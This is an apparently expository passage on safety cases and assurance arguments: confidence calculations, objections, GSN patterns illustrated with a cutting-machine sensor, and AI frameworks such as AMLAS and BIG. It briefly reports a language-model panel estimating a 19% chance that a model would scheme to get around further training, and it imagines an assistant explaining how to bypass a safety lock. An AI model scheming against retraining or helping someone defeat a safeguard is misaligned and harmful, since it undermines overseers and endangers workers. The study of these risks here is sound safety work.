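A determined reviewer can always think of another objection, so Assurance 2.0 needs a rule for when to stop looking for them. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes one from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Knowing that a system is safe would require omniscience, so people can achieve at most a well-justified belief. A belief is indefeasible if its holders have considered and answered the credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision.

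Small doubts may remain, like the one about the earthquake. The developer has to assess how many there are and how serious each one is. A few minor warnings from a program that checks code for errors may be negligible, but hundreds may not be.

Calling a safety case indefeasible is a judgement about how good the search for doubts was, and that judgement can be wrong because there may be doubts nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility a very demanding criterion, so they want people to look at a case from several angles: its logic, the probability of its claims, the doubts raised against it and the risks that remain.

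Barrett and colleagues found this difficult to apply to AI. The safety case they studied claims that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and relies partly on the developer watching for such attacks after release. Some doubt will remain about whether the developer would notice one. Before accepting that doubt, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and damage of an attack that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that society or the system could recover from an attack, but they do not develop this argument.

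### Putting a number on confidence

The safety case for the cutting machine includes the claim that the chance of an injury is below 1 in 1,000 per year. A reviewer's confidence is a separate probability, which is how likely the reviewer thinks that claim is to be true. For example, a reviewer could be 80% confident that the chance of an injury is below 1 in 1,000 per year.

Putting a number on how convincing a safety case is would help people decide how much work a less dangerous system needs. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for much less critical software, as Rushby (2017) noted in a talk. If 71 objectives make a compelling case, engineers would like to know how much less compelling a case with 26 is.

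Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four claims about hazards, and also in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. The top claim needs all five to be true. If the doubts are independent, so that learning about one tells the reviewer nothing about the others, the confidence in all five is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The confidence is lower if at most one of the claims can be false, because the reviewer must then add up the doubts. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, which leaves 75% confidence. If all five doubts have the same cause, such as a dishonest laboratory that supplied all the evidence, the claims are either all true or all false, and the confidence stays at 95%.

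| Claims that must all hold | Doubts never coincide | Doubts are independent | Doubts always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims at 95% each | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 claims at 95% each | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 20 claims at 99% each | 80% | 82% | 99% |

A reviewer who does not know how the doubts are related can rely only on the lowest estimate of confidence. In earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed multiplying the confidence in each claim when the claims are independent, and using the "sum of doubts" to calculate a cautious minimum.

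A shared cause of failure has the opposite effect when one of two safeguards is enough, because it makes both more likely to fail together. The two cameras that run the same software are an example.

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on a small part of the cyberattack case, the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline. The developer would have to notice the attack within a day, revise the safety case within another five, and switch off the model within one more. The researchers assigned these steps invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and invented others for the four side-claims. Multiplying the probabilities gave a confidence of about 20% in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero.

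They then worked backwards from 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and found that each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%, whichever calculation they used. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that executives will switch off a profitable model on time, and a whole safety case has many more parts than this one.

Part of the problem is that each new claim lowers the result, so a thorough case scores worse than a sketchy one that leaves the same assumptions unstated. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Their new method starts by identifying why a step has several subclaims. If tests and an analysis of the code address the same concern in different ways, having both can raise confidence in the claim they support. The old calculations may still be appropriate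 for steps that need every subclaim for a separate reason.

### Whether the numbers can be trusted

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined the methods available at the time, 12 by Rushby's count, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They found little evidence that any would give working engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually showed that their method gave a plausible answer in one example, without running a controlled experiment or checking it against past systems. Graydon and Holloway also found cases in which the methods gave implausible answers.

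Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have found the argument sound, so they don't need the number to detect bad reasoning. They also say their 2025 method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This answers the complaint about implausible results but doesn't supply the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

Engineers are sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues report interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Several doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single reliable figure.

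Verbal estimates can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious worries about how the seals would behave in the cold. They advise using numbers mainly to compare arguments and to find where more evidence would help most. Barrett and colleagues came to the same view after their attempt.

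The calculations also need starting numbers, which are usually an expert's opinion. Barrett and colleagues tested whether language models could provide them using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

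The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have incentives not to shut down a model. It put the chance that a model would scheme to get around further training at 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but it may still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model have the same training data and are likely to make the same mistakes. Nobody has a record of which defeaters turned out to be true in a large number of AI safety cases, so the panel's accuracy on defeaters can't be checked the way it can on Metaculus questions with known answers.

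### The main objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show in a safety case that a system is safe will be subject to confirmation bias. They will look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Hobbs went further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) and said that research had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

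Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in building a safety case, and they make the search for defeaters a required part of the case. Authors can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe, or start from the claim that it is unsafe and try to refute it. These measures help bring doubts into the argument, but they can't make a supplier who wants to sell a system look hard for reasons not to, which is why the independence of the challengers matters so much.

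In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

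Engineers call this "paper safety". Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Their own remedy is to base the safety case on risk management throughout development, so that engineers identify hazards while they can still change the design. A safety case written at the end can only describe a finished system. The Nimrod case also had to start from a finished aircraft, but the people who wrote it could still have found the hazard, so timing alone does not explain the failure.

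Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection about frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make developers worse at working out what is true, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think his criticism applies more to AI safety cases that concentrate on deployment than to the method as older industries use it.

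A company that has announced a release date and then asks its staff for a safety case has told them what the conclusion should be. Asking them to collect evidence without having to reach a conclusion would reduce the pressure to reach that one. Somebody would still have to decide whether the evidence justified the release, and a written argument lets others check that decision. A company could ask for both the evidence and the argument, and let its staff report that the evidence does not support a release.

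### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Most research on this question concerns what practitioners think. For the NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the literature and interviewed people who use assurance cases. They listed the benefits that supporters claim, with the evidence for and against each. Interviews can show that engineers find it useful to write down their reasoning, but not how many accidents this prevented.

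It is hard to tell from accident records whether safety cases reduce accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a difference might take decades to appear. Regulators also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when companies are changing their equipment and management too. If accidents then become less common, any of these changes could be the reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that civil aviation has had no accidents from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. But aircraft makers also follow detailed standards, test heavily and review each other's code, so we can't tell from this record how much structured arguments contributed. A better test would be to give reviewers safety cases with known faults and compare how many they find with and without a structured argument, or with and without instructions to look for defeaters. The number of faults found is easier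 to measure than a reduction in accidents.

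## Reusable patterns and independence from the implementation

Suppose the supplier of the cutting machine sells a second one to another factory. The second machine needs its own safety case, and the quickest way to write it is to copy the first and change the names. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, found that such copying was already common. They explain in *Safety Case Patterns* that it is risky because an assumption that was true in one factory may be false in the next. Companies also lose track of where text has been copied, so if somebody finds a fault in the argument, nobody knows which other safety cases contain it.

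*Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997) proposed a more careful form of reuse, the safety-case pattern, which leaves blanks for the details of each system. A pattern usually covers only part of a safety case, such as how to divide a claim among hazards, and an author can combine several patterns in one case.

### What a pattern contains

The idea of reusable patterns comes from architecture. Christopher Alexander studied why people enjoy some buildings and streets and avoid others, and tried to write down what the successful ones had in common. For example, a courtyard attracts people if it has a second exit, a view out and something to look at, such as a fountain, but stays empty if it has three solid walls and only one way in. Programmers later applied the idea to software design and added a fixed set of headings for describing each pattern. Kelly and McDermid adopted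 these headings because a diagram doesn't show users where they should *not* apply the pattern.

The current GSN standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), also calls for a written description with every pattern. Of the twelve topics it lists for this description, four matter most to someone choosing a pattern. The intent is what the pattern is meant to achieve. The structure is the argument itself, including the parts left open. Applicability covers the circumstances in which the pattern works and the information an author needs before using it. The consequences are the work that remains after the pattern has been used.

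Kelly and McDermid give a full example, a pattern for arguing that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They record an argument about an industrial press as a known use. The description includes the following:

- The intent is to argue that a system's developers have dealt with its identified risks according to the ALARP principle.
- The structure divides the top claim into three: no intolerable risks are present, all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and all remaining risks are negligible.
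- The pattern applies where people accept ALARP as the way to reason about risk. The author needs a list of hazards with their risk levels, definitions of the three classes of risk, and a definition of "disproportionate" expense.
- The consequences are a set of claims that still need support, such as the claim that further reduction of a particular risk would be disproportionately expensive.

The description also includes pitfalls to avoid, such as definitions that leave a gap between the classes. Suppose "intolerable" means a chance of injury above 1 in 1,000 per year and "tolerable" means between 1 in a million and 1 in 2,000. A hazard at 1 in 1,500 belongs to neither class, so it drops out of the argument even though nobody decided to ignore it.

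### The marks in a pattern diagram

An ordinary GSN diagram describes one system. To describe many systems at once, a pattern needs extra marks.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words in curly brackets, with a small triangle under the box | The author must replace the words with details of one system | "{Hazard X} can no longer occur" |
| Hollow diamond under the box | The claim still needs an argument or evidence | "The brake stops the blade in time", before anyone has tested the brake |
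| Solid ball on a link | The author repeats the branch as often as necessary | One branch for each hazard |
| Hollow ball on a link | The author may leave out the branch | A claim about software updates, for a machine that may have no software |
| Solid diamond where a link divides | The author chooses among the branches | "1 of 2": the hazard is gone, or its risk is now tolerable |

The triangle and the hollow diamond can appear on the same box. For example, the claim "{Hazard X} can no longer occur" needs a real hazard in place of the bracketed text, and then evidence.

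A number beside the solid ball gives the number of repetitions. Without a number, the author must include at least one copy, so a pattern that allows for none has to state this. Options and choices look similar, but an author can omit an optional branch and still have a complete argument, while a choice requires taking at least one of its branches. Earlier versions of the standard led people to confuse the two, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021).

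A choice can also make an author address a question that is easy to skip. In another of Kelly and McDermid's patterns, the author argues that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. Anyone who uses the pattern must then show either that the functions don't affect each other or that their interactions are harmless. This is the problem of the aeroplane with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings.

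### Filling in a pattern, step by step

Instantiating a pattern means filling its placeholders with the claims, context and evidence of one system. The following example applies the ALARP pattern to the cutting machine, using invented figures.

1. The author starts with the definitions, because everything else depends on them. The factory decides that a chance of injury above 1 in 1,000 per year is intolerable, anything below 1 in a million is negligible, and everything from one limit to the other is tolerable. It also needs a rule for when a precaution costs too much. Kelly and McDermid warn that without an agreed rule, engineers may put very different amounts of effort into equal risks.

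2. The author sorts the hazards. Before the factory took any precautions, the machine had a 1 in 200 chance per year of injuring someone by restarting while they were inside, which is intolerable. The risk from a blade that stops too late is tolerable, and the risk from an earthquake that moves the camera is negligible.

3. The author repeats the right branch for each hazard and replaces "{Hazard X}" with its name.

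4. The author makes the choices. For the intolerable hazard, the pattern offers a choice between claiming that the hazard no longer exists and claiming that its risk has fallen to a tolerable level. The blade now stays locked until a worker presses a button outside the zone, which reduces the risk to 2 in 10,000 per year, so the author chooses the second claim.

5. That choice creates more work. The hazard is now a tolerable one, and the pattern requires three further claims about every tolerable hazard: it has to be present because of some benefit, the factory has taken measures against it, and reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. The branch for tolerable hazards now needs two copies, one for late stopping and one for restarting.

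6. The author adds evidence, such as restart tests and the price of a second lock, and checks that no marks remain. Under the GSN standard, a final argument may not contain unfilled places, except in a template that comes with the data for filling it.

7. The author connects the result to the rest of the safety case and checks that both have the same operating context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a claim that has to hold seven days a week, when the argument offered in support covers only Monday to Friday. Each argument may be sound, but the connection between them is not.

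Authors can do much of this while engineers are still designing the system. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and factory robots, in which each phase has its own pattern. In the first phase, the team defines what the system can do and where it will operate, lists the situations it will meet there and validates both. Finally, the team puts the resulting documents into an argument that it has defined the operating context completely and correctly. The patterns from all the phases link to form a safety case, which grows with the design.

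### Patterns, templates, taxonomies and finished cases

A taxonomy sorts the parts of safety cases into types. For example, Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about what an AI model can do from claims about the limits it must stay within. A taxonomy helps people use terms consistently, but it doesn't specify which claims a particular argument needs or how to connect them.

"Template" has two meanings. Lee and colleagues use it for a blueprint of a complete safety case, and "pattern" for a fragment that captures a proven way of dealing with one problem. In the GSN standard, a template is a special kind of pattern that needs no further development, together with a table of data. It avoids drawing the same branch many times. The standard's example is aircraft software that might contribute to hazards. The software that controls an engine's fuel could contribute to fuel starvation through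 fuel distribution, the fuel pump or the cut-off valve, and to fuel exhaustion through monitoring or jettisoning fuel. One branch and a table with five entries can replace five almost identical branches, and a software tool could draw the full diagram from the table.

A finished safety case covers one system and has no unfilled placeholders. A completed pattern may form part of a finished case, but it is still the supplier's own argument, not a certificate from an independent body.

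### What "independent of the implementation" means

The ALARP pattern could apply to a cutting machine or a chemical plant. A pattern for detecting people near a machine is more specific, but it can still leave open whether to use a camera, a laser or a pressure mat. Writers on AI safety cases have no settled definition of this independence from the implementation, although IT security does.

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, distinguishes two kinds of document. A Protection Profile is an "implementation-independent statement of security needs" for a type of product. A Security Target is an "implementation-dependent statement of security requirements" for one product. Customers can write a Protection Profile, and a developer then writes a Security Target for its own product. The Security Target may conform to one or more Protection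 Profiles. Customers can use the evaluation results to compare products.

Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025) is a draft update of a security chip profile that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified in 2014. It applies only to chips, but they can come from different manufacturers. A profile is therefore independent of the design of each product of its type, and whoever writes it has to decide how broad that type should be.

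Developers can conform to a profile in three ways. Under strict conformance, the Security Target must contain every requirement in the profile and may add others. Under exact conformance, the developer may not add requirements from elsewhere. Under demonstrable conformance, the developer may solve the security problem differently if the solution is equivalent or more restrictive.

As a working definition, then, a safety case pattern is implementation-independent if its author can state it without referring to the technology or design that a particular system uses to meet its claims. The author can check this by imagining a different technology and rereading every fixed sentence in the pattern. "The training pictures include crouching people" can't be part of such a pattern because it makes no sense for a laser. "The sensor detects crouching people" can be true or false of either a camera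 or a laser.

A Protection Profile states needs, while a safety-case pattern must also explain why meeting its lower claims would be enough to establish the top one. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, comes closer to such a pattern. It describes the claims that people would expect in any software safety case and allows different ways of supporting them.

Because the definition depends on where the author draws the line, a safety case can have implementation-independent claims at the top and technology-specific patterns below. McDermid and colleagues do this for autonomous systems, which they represent as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Developers can build parts of this cycle with machine learning or with conventional components. One set of patterns covers the whole system. A second set covers the parts that use machine learning,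 while the other parts go through established engineering processes.

### Independence from the application

A safety case can also cover a fixed product and leave its use open. The European railway standard EN 50129 provides for a generic product safety case, which covers equipment, such as a train detector, that a railway can install in many places. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, and a specific application safety case covers one installation. Both can rely on the generic product case for whatever doesn't depend on the site.

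ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar idea called a "safety element out of context". For instance, a chip maker may develop a chip before knowing which car will use it. The chip maker has to assume what the car will require, and the carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold. *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, by Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, addresses the related problem of extending the safety case for software in one application to cover its use in another by analysing what has changed.

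A supplier's generic product case for a laser scanner is independent of the application. It could describe the beams in detail while leaving open whether the scanner guards a saw or a press, but replacing the scanner with a camera would require a new case. An implementation-independent pattern allows that replacement, though the use still matters. McDermid and colleagues point out that a care home and a factory might use physically identical humanoid robots and still face different hazards.

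### One pattern for two sensors

The following pattern is for arguing that a sensor almost always detects people near a machine early enough for the machine to stop. It applies to machines that are safe once they have stopped, in places where somebody can list the ways people enter. It would not suit a crane that drops its load when the power goes off. Its consequences include the need for separate arguments about the brake and restarting.

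The top claim is that {sensor} is acceptably unlikely to miss a person who enters {zone} and gives {machine} enough time to stop, in {operating context}. The claims below it are:

- Detection, with one copy for each kind of entry: {sensor} misses fewer than {limit} of the people who enter by {kind of entry}. The author supports this with trials, with an analysis of how the sensor works that tests confirm, or with both.
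- Timing: {sensor} sends the stop signal within {detection time} after a person crosses the edge of {zone}.
- Faults, with one copy for each fault that could blind the sensor: {machine} stops within {fault time} after {fault}.
- Version: the installed {sensor} has the version, position and settings that the evidence covers.
- Updates, which the author may leave out: after any change to how {sensor} detects people, it still meets the detection and timing claims.

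Some places in the pattern have the same contents whichever sensor the factory buys. The machine is the cutting machine, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the factory has found that people enter the zone by walking, crouching or crawling. The remaining figures are again invented.

The first sensor is the camera with a neural network. Its supplier chooses to test it with trials. Because the detection claim has three copies, one for each kind of entry, the supplier needs 2,995 trials without a miss for each kind, or 8,985 in total. This is three times as many as for one representative mixture, but the supplier no longer has to know how often people crouch or crawl. If the network exceeds the limit for even one kind of entry, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the trials for that kind, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all three sets. The extra trials also make it harder for a good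 network to pass. A network that misses 1 person in 10,000, however they enter, has only a 41% chance of getting through all 8,985 trials.

The second sensor is a laser scanner with a fixed rule. It sweeps a beam of infrared light across the zone 20 centimetres above the floor and measures how long the light takes to return. If two neighbouring measurements detect an object inside the zone on two sweeps in a row, the scanner sends the stop signal. It doesn't recognise people, so a box would stop the blade too. In Common Criteria terms, this is a more restrictive solution to the same problem.

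The supplier of the scanner can get much of its support from geometry. The scanner takes a measurement every half a degree, so the gap between neighbouring measurements is

gap = distance × tan(0.5°)

At 4 metres, the scanner's measurements are 3.5 centimetres apart, so they always hit a leg 7 centimetres wide at least twice. A crawling person may enter with a forearm only 5 centimetres wide. To always hit the forearm twice, the scanner must take measurements at most 2.5 centimetres apart, which it does only out to about 2.8 metres. If the far corner of the zone is 3.5 metres away, the supplier has to add a second scanner on the other side.

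The scanner also needs enough of its infrared light to reflect back. Suppose it works only if a person's clothing reflects at least 2% of that light. If 1 entry in 500 involves clothing too dark for the scanner to detect, the miss rate is 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, even though the scanner follows its rule perfectly. The supplier therefore needs evidence about what people wear as well as about the laser.

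| Claim that stays the same | Neural-network camera | Laser scanner with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, for each kind of entry | Lower claim: the trials represent real entries. Assumption: the lighting stays within the tested range. Evidence: 2,995 trials without a miss for each kind | Lower claim: two measurements hit every person. Assumption: clothing reflects at least 2% of the light. Evidence: geometry, tests with dark rods, measurements of work clothes |
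| The stop signal goes out within the detection time | Time: 0.15 seconds. Evidence: recordings of the slowest responses | Time: 0.08 seconds. Evidence: the duration of two sweeps |
| A fault that blinds the sensor stops the blade | Fault: the cable breaks. Evidence: tests with the cable pulled out | Fault: dirt covers the window. Evidence: tests with the window covered |
| The installed sensor matches the evidence | Evidence: automatic checks of the network and the camera's position | Evidence: the measured height of the scanner and a record of its settings |
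| The sensor still works after an update | The author keeps this claim. Evidence: new trials after retraining | The author leaves this claim out, because the rule never changes |

The calculation for the whole machine uses the timing claim. With the scanner, detection takes 0.08 seconds, the signal 0.05 and the blade 0.3, a total of 0.43 seconds. A person moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.86 metres in that time, which is within the 1 metre available.

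### What the pattern makes easier

If the factory replaces the camera with the scanner, it doesn't have to rebuild the whole argument. The list of entries, the limit on missed people and the evidence about the brake still apply. The camera trials no longer count, and the table shows which claims relied on them. If the argument were a single long report about "the safety of the camera system", somebody would first have to work out which paragraphs depended on the camera.

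A buyer can also compare the two sensors against the same claim before choosing one. Both suppliers have to address a person who crawls, so the scanner's supplier can't leave crawling out just because the geometry is inconvenient. The comparison doesn't produce a single score, because the camera's support is a statistical result with 95% confidence and the scanner's is a calculation that depends on certain assumptions. A reviewer still has to judge which is more convincing in this hall.

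People can criticise a pattern before anyone has collected evidence. A maintenance worker who reads the list of entries might point out that people also climb in over the rail. That entry is easy to add at this stage, but adding it after 8,985 trials would require another 2,995. Reading the ALARP pattern this way also reveals a weakness, because it sorts hazards one at a time and includes no claim about their total risk. Ten hazards with a risk of 1 in 2,000 per year would each count as tolerable under the factory's definitions, but together they could come to 1 in 200, five times the intolerable level.

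An unfilled place in a pattern also shows where evidence is missing. If nobody has measured the reflectivity of the work clothes, the pattern still has an open diamond under that branch, whereas a report written from scratch might never mention clothing. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) evaluates a set of patterns in two real-world case studies, and one of its criteria is whether the patterns reveal such gaps. Two case studies can show that engineers are able to use patterns on real systems, but measuring how many more gaps they find with patterns would require comparing teams that work on the same system with and without them.

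### How patterns go wrong

The easiest way to make a pattern fit every technology is to make it vague. "{Sensor} performs adequately in {hall}" meets the definition of implementation independence, but a reviewer couldn't say what result would make it false. The detection claim avoids this by requiring a number, a kind of entry and a count of missed people, leaving only the values open. Some functions have no such measure. Finding one is much harder for "the system gives harmless advice" than for "the sensor detects people", so a pattern for advice is more likely to use words like "adequate" and "appropriate".

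A sentence can also depend on a technology without mentioning it. The timing claim refers to when "a person crosses the edge". The camera looks down from above and reacts to the first part of the body that crosses, which may be an outstretched hand. The scanner reacts only when a leg crosses, 20 centimetres above the floor. The zone begins 1 metre beyond arm's reach of the blade, but someone who leans forward may reach 0.3 metres further, which leaves 0.7 metres. With the scanner, a person can move 0.86 metres before the blade stops and could therefore touch it. Both suppliers can fill in the timing claim truthfully, but only the machine with the camera is safe. Whoever wrote the pattern probably had a camera in mind and didn't notice the assumption. Trying a pattern on at least two very different technologies before publishing it would catch some of these mistakes.

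Some hazards come from the sensor itself. A camera might fall from the ceiling, and an overly strong laser could damage someone's eyes. Because the scanner stops the blade for any object, a hall full of boxes and trolleys might cause 20 unnecessary stops a day, until a worker tapes over the window or switches the scanner off. The pattern includes none of these hazards because its author started from the function, not a device. One remedy is to add a claim, repeated for each hazard, that {sensor} creates no new hazard without adequate precautions. Someone who has studied the actual device then has to list the hazards. McDermid and colleagues build this into their process. Most of its phases work down from what the system is supposed to do, and one works up from the ways its parts can fail, including the mistakes of machine-learning components.

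A faulty pattern can spread its fault to every safety case that uses it. Patterns have names and a single source, so a company can find the affected cases more easily than it could after uncontrolled copying. But the fault may also reach more cases, because engineers are more willing to trust a published pattern than a paragraph from a colleague's old report. Kelly and McDermid's instructions for the ALARP pattern contain a slip. Kelly and McDermid tell authors that a reference to the hazard log is enough to support the claim of no intolerable risks if no "tolerable" risks were ever present, when they evidently mean "intolerable". An author who followed the instructions literally could cite the log to support that claim for a machine with one intolerable hazard and no tolerable ones.

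Careless authors can also make mistakes when they fill in a sound pattern. They may replace the names but keep the numbers, so that a limit of 1 in 1,000, which one factory chose for a machine that people approach five times a year, ends up in the safety case of a machine that people approach five times an hour. Some leftovers are easy to see, as in the GSN standard's engine example, where one completed claim still refers to "Fuel Control software Y", although the "Y" belonged to the placeholder. Other mistakes are harder to find. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that when a table of data has a blank line, a reader may not be able to tell whether the author left it blank on purpose or forgot to fill it in. It also advises authors to consider whether they need to justify differences in the number of entries, such as three hazards for one piece of software and two for another.

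Software can check that every bracket is filled, but not that the contents are true. For the cutting machine, a reviewer could ask the author where each value came from. A good answer for the speed at which people walk through the gate would be that it was measured in this hall, not that it was already in the pattern.

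## Patterns and argument types proposed for AI

The camera above the cutting machine uses AI only to detect people, and the factory can count how many it misses. But if the factory also installs an assistant, built on another company's language model, to answer workers' questions about the machine, nobody can list in advance everything a worker might ask or the assistant might reply. For example, it might tell a worker in a hurry how to bypass the lock on the blade.

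### What AI changes

Engineers normally specify what a system should do, build it and then check it against the specification. According to Lee and colleagues, developers of large AI models instead train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Because nobody specified most of its abilities, engineers can't trace them back to a requirement or a design document. Testers discover some of them only by using the model much as the public would.

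The same model may also behave differently with another prompt, a connection to a database or a tool that lets it run programs, so testing the model alone doesn't show whether the factory's assistant is safe. There may be no record of right answers to check the assistant's output against, and its supplier may change the model without notice.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases for older technologies already deal with chance, human error and gradual change. But with AI, people discover many of the hazards only after training, so they have to keep revising the argument. Few authors have worked out how to do this. In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth linked the claims in a safety case to monitoring after release.

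### AMLAS: one machine-learning component

The University of York has a detailed method for components such as the camera's network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a safety-case pattern with the evidence from that stage. The factory examples in this table are invented.

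| Stage | What the team does | For the camera's network |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the component has to meet | Report anyone who crosses the edge of the zone within 0.15 seconds |
| Requirements | Translates them into terms that suit a machine-learning model | Recognise the person in at least one of the first four images |
| Data | Defines, collects and checks the data | Include people who crouch, crawl or carry boxes |
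| Learning | Creates the model and tests it | Train the network and try it on new pictures |
| Verification | Checks the model against its safety requirements | Stage entries into the zone |
| Deployment | Installs the model in the system and tests the two together | Connect the controller and measure the whole response |

The camera takes 30 images a second, so at least four arrive within 0.15 seconds of a person crossing the edge. If the network fails verification, the team may have to return to the data or even to the requirements.

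In AMLAS, requirements are independent of the implementation at the scoping stage but become specific to it at the requirements stage. Hawkins and colleagues want the scoping requirement to be "independent of any ML technology or metric". In their example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian, this becomes a requirement that no box be more than 10% too large in any dimension. A laser scanner could meet the original requirement, but the box requirement would not apply to it.

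The whole argument assumes that the scoping requirement is correct. If the blade could reach someone after 0.1 seconds, a network that always responded within 0.15 seconds would satisfy AMLAS and leave the machine dangerous. The safety case for the whole machine has to support that assumption. It should also take account of other safeguards, since a separate light curtain would make the factory less reliant on the network.

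*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian-detection component of an emergency braking system. It counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process, which is a lot of work for one component. AMLAS also focuses on models that developers train on labelled examples before use. The factory could follow it for the camera but not for the assistant, because the supplier of the language model chose the training data and the factory may never see it.

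### The BIG argument: the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place arguments about models within a larger structure. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the ethical, social and technical claims, so that a change in one prompts a review of the others. A grounded one starts from hazards and established safety practice, however new the technology. The structure has four linked parts:

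- The ethics argument explains which trade-offs the developers made and why the people affected, or their representatives, should accept them.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole system and the precautions against them, including backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers a model trained for one task. It uses the AMLAS patterns.
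- The argument for a general-purpose model covers the dangerous abilities of models such as large language models, and the guardrails around them. Its evidence comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the links with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that giving a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous when the patient's blood pressure is already high. The developers can therefore penalise the model during training for recommending this, which makes the clinical and technical claims depend on each other.

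The ethics and system arguments don't assume a particular kind of model, but a change of technology still affects their content. If the factory replaced its camera with the laser scanner, the argument about a machine-learning model would no longer be needed. The system argument would need new evidence about dark clothing, and the ethics argument would become simpler because a scanner doesn't film the workers.

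Habli and colleagues criticise work on frontier AI for examining a model's abilities without considering where people will use it. A supplier may have good evidence that its language model can't help anyone build a weapon, but that evidence doesn't show the factory whether the assistant will explain how to bypass the lock. The BIG argument can include both claims but gives less guidance on proving them, especially for general-purpose models, for which Habli and colleagues describe the existing templates as preliminary.

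### The CSIRO framework

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, started from the parts of an argument and sorted claims into three types. An assertion states that a system is safe, or at least as safe as another. A constrained claim adds limits, such as "when authorised employees use it with text from internal documents". A capability claim states that the system can't do the harmful thing. This may be because the developers withheld the means, for example by not connecting it to industrial equipment, or because the model itself lacks the knowledge or refuses to help. If a separate filter does the refusing, they count it as an outside control. Someone who copies the model gets any refusals it learned in training, but not the filter.

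They distinguish six types of argument. A developer can argue that:

- several layers of protection together make the system safe
- the system is no worse than another
- its estimated risk is below a limit
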